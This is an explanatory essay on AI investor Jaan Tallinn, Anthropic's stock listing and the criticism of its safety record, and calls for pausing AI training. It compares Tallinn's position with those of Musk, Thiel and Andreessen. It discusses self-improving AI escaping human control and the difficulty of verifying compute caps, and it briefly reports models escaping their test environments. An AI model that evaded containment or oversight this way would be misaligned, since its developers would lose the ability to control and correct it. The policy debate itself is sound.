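Defenders of Anthropic argue that its example matters more than who owns it. A spokesperson told Nolan that the company had tried to create "a race to the top on safety" by showing that a careful lab can succeed commercially, so that others have to compete on safety too. Some evidence supports this. In 2023 Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy, which tied the training and release of more capable models to stronger safeguards. OpenAI and Google DeepMind later published their own frameworks, though they may have been responding partly to governments, which were then asking for such commitments.

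The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, says that Anthropic weakened the policy in February 2026 by dropping its commitments to pause unilaterally. Rivals can copy a weaker policy as easily as a stronger one. Tallinn's account of the race implies that such commitments were unlikely to last from the start.

The other argument in Anthropic's favour is that its success will pay for safety work. Its seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares. *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) values their combined holding at about $99 billion before the listing, and it was worth a little more than $160 billion at the end of the first day of trading. At that price the pledge comes to almost $130 billion. One percent of that would exceed the world's annual spending on AI safety, if Tallinn's figure of less than $1 billion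 is right. The company has also promised 5% of its shares to a public benefit fund, and many of its 5,300 employees are expected to give to causes that effective altruists favour.

But Anthropic told investors in its filing that the founders' pledge is voluntary and that they can revoke it. The founders have promised the money to charity in general, and the fund may spend some of its share on the effects of AI on jobs. Even money for AI safety can have mixed results. Tallinn said on Manifold that many techniques from technical safety research had also helped to make AI more capable, and that it is much easier to be sure of having an impact than of having a good one. The amount of money promised also depends on Anthropic's share price, so anyone counting on the money has a reason to want the company to do well.

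The most public attack on Anthropic's reputation for safety came on 18 November, the day before trading began, when the Center for AI Safety published the "MisAnthropic Statement". Its signatories call Anthropic "not a safe AI company" (Constantin, 2026, *‘Not a safe AI company’*). They accuse the company of racing to be the first to build self-improving AI while warning that such AI could escape human control, and of using its reputation for safety to win over investors, staff and the public. The Center added that Anthropic had presented recursive self-improvement to investors as a core advantage and had lobbied to weaken AI safety bills.

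The economist Oliver Hart and the computer scientist Judea Pearl signed it, but so did Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible, and Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of the rival lab xAI. People who want AI to go faster and people who want it to stop can both resent Anthropic, so the range of signatories is weak evidence about whether Tallinn's investment made the race more dangerous. The charge about self-improvement is more relevant, because if it is fair, a company he backed for its caution is now raising money on the process he fears most.

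Nolan found similar anger among safety researchers. Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, told her that many researchers he knows think Anthropic is the company most likely to get everyone killed. On the day of the listing, more than 100 protesters gathered outside Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters to demand a ban on recursive self-improvement. One of them, Jacob Coxon, had resigned from Anthropic in September over safety.

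Tallinn has ties to the people behind the statement. In its 2025 round, his fund recommended money for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the Center's lobbying arm. Max Tegmark, who founded the Future of Life Institute with him, signed the statement. Constantin's list of prominent names does not include Tallinn.

His support for such groups is some evidence against the suspicion that $18 billion in shares has bought his silence. So is his statement in December 2026, reported in *Anthropic backer Tallinn on AI training* (Dina, 2026), that AI training "needs to stop". He was also calling Anthropic the safest of the labs in 2023, when investors valued it at about 1/350 of what it was worth after its first day of trading, so his recent fortune can't explain that opinion. But he already owned shares then. When asked on Manifold why some well-informed people dismiss the dangers of AI, he said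 the most obvious reason was financial interest. He doesn't dismiss those dangers, but his own financial interest could still make him readier to excuse Anthropic than its competitors. Declining a board seat didn't remove this conflict, because he kept the shares.

Moskovitz dealt with the same conflict differently. Like Tallinn, he funds AI safety work, invested in Anthropic's Series A and served as a board observer. In early 2025 he and his wife, Cari Tuna, moved their stake into a nonprofit so that they would not personally profit from selling it. Matrice Jacobine (2026), in *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*, quotes his statement to the New York Times for the listing. He said that the couple had invested "to promote safety, not racing", and that Anthropic and every other frontier company should slow down.

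Tallinn had voiced similar doubts more than three years earlier, but Forbes still counts his shares as part of his personal fortune. Moskovitz's transfer answers the charge that he is getting rich from a race he deplores. He still has some interest in Anthropic's success, since the nonprofit will have more to spend if the company prospers. Outsiders can't judge how much this matters because his spokesman declined to name the nonprofit.

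## His calls for a pause, compared with Musk, Thiel and Andreessen

Tallinn has backed four public appeals about AI since 2023. The first was for a six-month pause, and the latest, in December 2026, was for a halt with no end date.

### What he has asked for

The first appeal came in March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, from the Future of Life Institute, which Tallinn co-founded. The institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked all AI labs to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It called for a public, verifiable pause that included every key developer, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the labs didn't agree quickly. Labs and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety rules, and work on existing systems could continue. Tallinn and Elon Musk both signed. A year later, Aguirre's *The Pause Letter*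 (2024) reported more than 30,000 signatures, but no pause had followed.

Tallinn told Manifold that the Future of Life Institute had debated the time limit internally and chose six months partly to make it "very legible" that no pause is feasible without government intervention. The institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) had a different emphasis. Its "central hope" was that the racing companies would stop and work out together how to proceed more safely. Both accounts may be true, but Tallinn's came three years later and makes a failure look like a successful demonstration. The labs' refusal showed only that they wouldn't stop for an open letter, which they could ignore with few consequences.

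On 30 May 2023 Tallinn and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a much milder statement from the Center for AI Safety. Its single sentence says that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It doesn't propose any measures, so signing it didn't commit anyone to stop training models.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute called for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". The ban would stay until there was broad scientific consensus that the work would be safe and controllable, and strong public support for it. More than 71,000 people have signed the statement. It puts the burden of proof on developers, since the ban has no end date. But the ban would be hard to apply, because superintelligence is defined by what a system can do, and a lab may learn that only after training it.

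Tallinn went further in his BBC interview of December 2026. Dina reported that he expects "extinction in the next few years" if people don't keep AI under control. He asked for a moratorium on training, with current models left in use while people prepare the next steps more carefully. International Business Times' *Control AI Or Risk 'Extinction In The Next Few Years'* (2026) says the halt would cover frontier models, while Daily Baltic mentions only "AI models", which could include far more.

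On Manifold, Tallinn declined to state his probability of doom because he feared a self-fulfilling prophecy. He did say it would be about 80% if he gave up working on AI risk and spent his time dancing. His unconditional estimate can't be much lower unless he thinks his own work makes an enormous difference.

Tallinn told the BBC that the process of AI helping to build more AI "needs to stop". Although he is a large Anthropic shareholder, he also welcomed the Trump administration's decision to block the public release of one of the company's most advanced models, according to The Brussels Times' *Skype co-founder fears human exctinction due to AI* (2026). But blocking a release doesn't stop the process he fears, because a lab can use an unreleased model to build the next one.

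Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has asked for less than a halt. His November 2026 plan would make labs wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build its successor. This targets self-improvement more directly than a release ban does, but it would only slow the process.

### The four players

Tallinn describes the politics of AI as a game with four players. He told Hsu that the AI companies "don't really have much free will" because they are racing each other. The US government is the most powerful player but deeply conflicted, since almost all of its economic and competitive advantage comes from those companies. Tallinn calls the Chinese government the joker. It says sensible things about AI, but he can't tell what is behind them. The rest of the world has most of the people and economic resources, and hardly uses the bargaining power this gives it.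 He thinks that would change quickly if other countries were as alarmed about AI as Denmark was by American threats to annex Greenland.

This scheme has no separate role for Chinese AI companies. Hsu, who had just visited researchers in Beijing and Shenzhen, said that China's government would find it natural to restrain its companies once its leaders believed in the danger. Tallinn agreed.

The American government has since restrained an AI company without accepting Tallinn's reasons. In September 2026 Trump dismissed warnings that AI threatens humanity, according to IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Dismisses AI Doomsday Warnings as a Hoax* (2026), yet his administration had blocked an Anthropic model. Campaigners may therefore get some of what they want without persuading a president, but a government that acts for other reasons may stop well short of a moratorium.

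Britain no longer fits the description "asleep at the wheel". On 30 November its prime minister, Andy Burnham, warned that AI could advance faster than humans can control it and said he wanted a G-20 agreement in 2027 (The Straits Times, *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026). Six days later his business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, appeared on the same BBC programme as Tallinn and rejected a British law to slow or regulate frontier AI. Reynolds feared that Britain would lose access to the most advanced models (Constantin, *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'*, 2026).

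The Labour MP Liam Byrne replied that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. Tallinn has this sort of bargaining power in mind. It would work much better if many countries used it together, because an American company could give up the British market far more easily than the British, European, Indian and Japanese markets at once.

### Objections to a pause

When AI companies call for regulation, critics often suspect that the biggest developers want rules that protect their lead, which is known as regulatory capture. This objection applies better to licences, which a rich company can afford and a start-up can't, than to a halt that binds everyone. The halt Tallinn wants would still favour the current leaders in one way, because they could keep selling their existing models without spending money on new ones or facing newer rivals. But investors in Anthropic have paid for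 the expectation of much better models, so a long moratorium would probably cost Tallinn a great deal of money.

Others dismiss predictions of catastrophe as hype for the product. The Future of Life Institute answered in its FAQs that many labs say they aim to build human-level AI, and that it knew of no barrier to reaching it. It admitted that it might be wrong, but said the implications would be profound if it was right. That is a reasonable answer to people who think AI is weak, but it doesn't address the suspicion that companies advertise their products by calling them dangerous. That suspicion hardly fits Tallinn, since he wants governments to stop companies from making the next product.

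The objection about China has become stronger as Tallinn's demands have grown. In 2023 the institute could answer that six months was too short for other countries to catch up. That answer doesn't work for an open-ended moratorium, because a country that ignored it would eventually overtake those that complied. Tallinn agrees that a pause needs international coordination, and says the Chinese have, "in their words at least", been open to it. He also admits he has little idea what is happening there, so other countries would need a way to check that China was keeping its word.

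Fortune (2023) pointed out that the 2023 letter called for a verifiable pause without explaining how to verify it. The institute suggested limiting the computing power used in a training run, which most researchers then considered a good proxy for the resulting model's capability. Only a few developers could afford the largest runs, so inspectors would have had few places to watch.

By December 2026 such a limit looked less reliable. Anthropic said that most of its Claude models that year had used fewer than 10^26 computing operations, the threshold in California's 2025 law on frontier models. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, also argued against a different limit, based on how well a model predicts text after pre-training. That measure doesn't include what a model gains from reinforcement learning, a later stage that teaches skills such as coding. Labs under such a cap might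 do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be riskier. The limits would apply to his own company, but his technical point is sound.

With a complete halt, governments would not have to choose a number, but they would still have to define training, because companies regularly adjust models already in use. Allowing those adjustments would let companies make existing models much more capable during the halt, while banning them might prevent companies from fixing dangerous faults.

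### "Doomers" and people who would accept replacement

Tallinn dislikes the word "doomer". He told Hsu he doesn't want to be a "literal doomer", someone who thinks nothing can be done. He also mentioned Yudkowsky's retort that if people like them are doomers, the other side is an "AI death cult".

Hsu asked Tallinn whether some people at the core of the big labs look forward to a worthy successor to humanity. Tallinn said yes, because the work attracts such people, and thought it reasonable to assume that they make up 10% to 15%. He was guessing from the people he knows and gave only one example. If he is roughly right, a warning about extinction could still persuade most people at the labs, but a minority wouldn't regard extinction as a disaster.

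### Elon Musk

Musk says he fell out with Google's co-founder Larry Page over this question, because Page called him a "speciesist" for putting humans ahead of machines. He has put the chance that AI will end humanity at 10% to 20%. Like Tallinn, he invested in DeepMind, and he has said he wanted to keep an eye on the technology. In 2015, he gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute and helped found OpenAI, which he presented as a safer alternative to Google.

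Musk registered his AI company, xAI, in Nevada on 9 March 2023, 13 days before the date on the pause letter he signed. When he launched it publicly that July, he said he would pause advanced AI if he could, but that this didn't seem realistic. He planned to build an AI that was as curious as possible, on the theory that it would find humanity too interesting to destroy. This is a weak safeguard, because an AI could find humans interesting and still harm them, as scientists often harm the mice they study.

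Musk has sometimes supported regulation that could bind his own company. In August 2024 he backed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the largest models to take safety measures. The governor vetoed it. In September 2026 he and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed Amodei's call for a slowdown. The institute had predicted something like this in 2023, when it said the labs would like a pause but felt pressure to keep up with one another.

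Musk's spending suggests the opposite. In January 2026 his AI company, xAI, raised $20 billion from investors, 2,000 times his gift to the institute, and the following month it became part of his rocket company, SpaceX. He also spent more than $250 million to help elect Trump in 2024. Musk and Tallinn both believe that a lab can't usefully slow down alone, but Musk took this as a reason to enter the race himself. His conduct is equally consistent with wanting everyone to stop at once and with wanting his competitors, who were far ahead of him in 2023, to wait while he catches up.

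### Peter Thiel

Peter Thiel, who co-founded PayPal and the data company Palantir, funded rationalist work on AI before Tallinn met Yudkowsky. He gave more than $1 million to Yudkowsky's institute, starting in the mid-2000s. DeepMind's founders met him through the institute's annual conference, and his venture firm, Founders Fund, became one of the company's first investors. He was also one of OpenAI's original backers.

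Thiel now attacks the people he used to fund. In lectures in San Francisco in 2025, he said the Antichrist of this century would be a Luddite who wanted to stop all science, "someone like Greta or Eliezer". He meant the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg and Yudkowsky. He gave more lectures on the Antichrist in Rome in March 2026.

Thiel's unusual theology contains a serious political argument. He accepts that technology can bring catastrophe, but he fears that frightened people will accept a world government to prevent it, and that such a government would be tyrannical and permanent. In a June 2025 interview with Ross Douthat of the New York Times, he described a global authority that controlled every computer and recorded every keystroke to stop anyone from programming a dangerous AI. He also regards technological stagnation as a great danger, and said that without AI there would be very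 little progress.

The strength of this argument depends on how much surveillance a moratorium needs. As long as training a frontier model takes an enormous data centre, inspectors can watch a few dozen buildings without monitoring everyone's computer use. The secure chip components that Tallinn has funded could help them. But if better methods keep reducing the computing power that training needs, a permanent ban would have to cover smaller and smaller computers, and would come closer to what Thiel describes. His objection is therefore much stronger against a ban lasting decades than against one lasting a few years. The Freedom Track in Tallinn's 2025 round suggests that he takes concentrated power seriously too.

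Thiel told Douthat that AI was roughly as important as the internet in the late 1990s, which makes a worldwide halt look like an overreaction. When Douthat asked whether he would prefer the human race to endure, Thiel hesitated for a long time before saying yes. He then talked about wanting to transform human beings radically, so the hesitation doesn't put him among Tallinn's 10% to 15%.

Thiel has funded AI companies and politicians who want AI to advance quickly. His firm Founders Fund invested in OpenAI and co-led Anthropic's $30 billion round in February 2026, so he and Tallinn have again backed the same lab. Thiel also gave about $15 million to support JD Vance's 2022 Senate campaign. As vice-president, Vance told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that the AI future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety".

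### Marc Andreessen

Marc Andreessen co-created an early web browser and co-founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Unlike Musk and Thiel, he rejects the argument for AI risk altogether. In his essay *Why AI Will Save the World* (June 2023), he says it is a category error to fear that AI will decide to kill us. He argues that living things have goals because evolution shaped them to survive, while AI is mathematics and code that people own and control.

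Tallinn would say that this confuses being alive with being dangerous. He made a similar complaint on Manifold about people, especially in Asia, who expect a competent machine to become conscious and then join human society. A virus has no wishes but can still kill millions of people. Andreessen's claim that people control AI also describes present systems, and Tallinn's main worry is that it will stop being true.

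Andreessen's argument is stronger when he asks what would falsify the hypothesis and how anyone would know that we were entering a danger zone. Tallinn has no precise answer. He can point to models that have escaped their test environments, but these escapes show only that developers' control is imperfect. Someone who expects extinction and someone who expects a series of manageable accidents could both have predicted them.

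The essay also says that some people are "paid to be doomers" and that readers should discount their statements accordingly. Tallinn is one of the funders, so the charge is partly against him. It is fair to ask who funds warnings about AI, but it is also fair to ask what financial interests lie behind reassurances, and Andreessen's firm has invested in both OpenAI and xAI.

Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (October 2023) says that slowing AI will cost lives and calls those deaths "a form of murder". It lists existential risk among the ideas used in a campaign against technology. Andreessen wants companies to build AI as fast as they can, with no legal barriers to open-source models, and he wants the United States to beat China to dominance in AI. His plan doesn't include the coordination with China that Tallinn hopes for.

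Andreessen and Tallinn both draw on the philosopher Nick Land, who in the 1990s described technology and capital as a single process that feeds on itself. Andreessen's manifesto borrows Land's phrase "techno-capital machine" for what drives growth and abundance. On Manifold, Tallinn said he liked a line of Land's about a future AI civilisation reaching back through capitalism to bring itself into existence, and said we were witnessing this. Both men see markets as a powerful force driving AI forward, but Andreessen expects the process to benefit people, while Tallinn thinks people will eventually become unnecessary to it.

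In August 2025 Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among the backers of Leading the Future, a group of political committees. It started with more than $100 million, roughly thirty times what Tallinn's fund recommended for AI policy campaigners that year. The group supports candidates who favour light, national rules for AI, and one of its first targets was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored an AI safety bill. The largest known response came from Anthropic, which in February 2026 gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates in favour of AI regulation.
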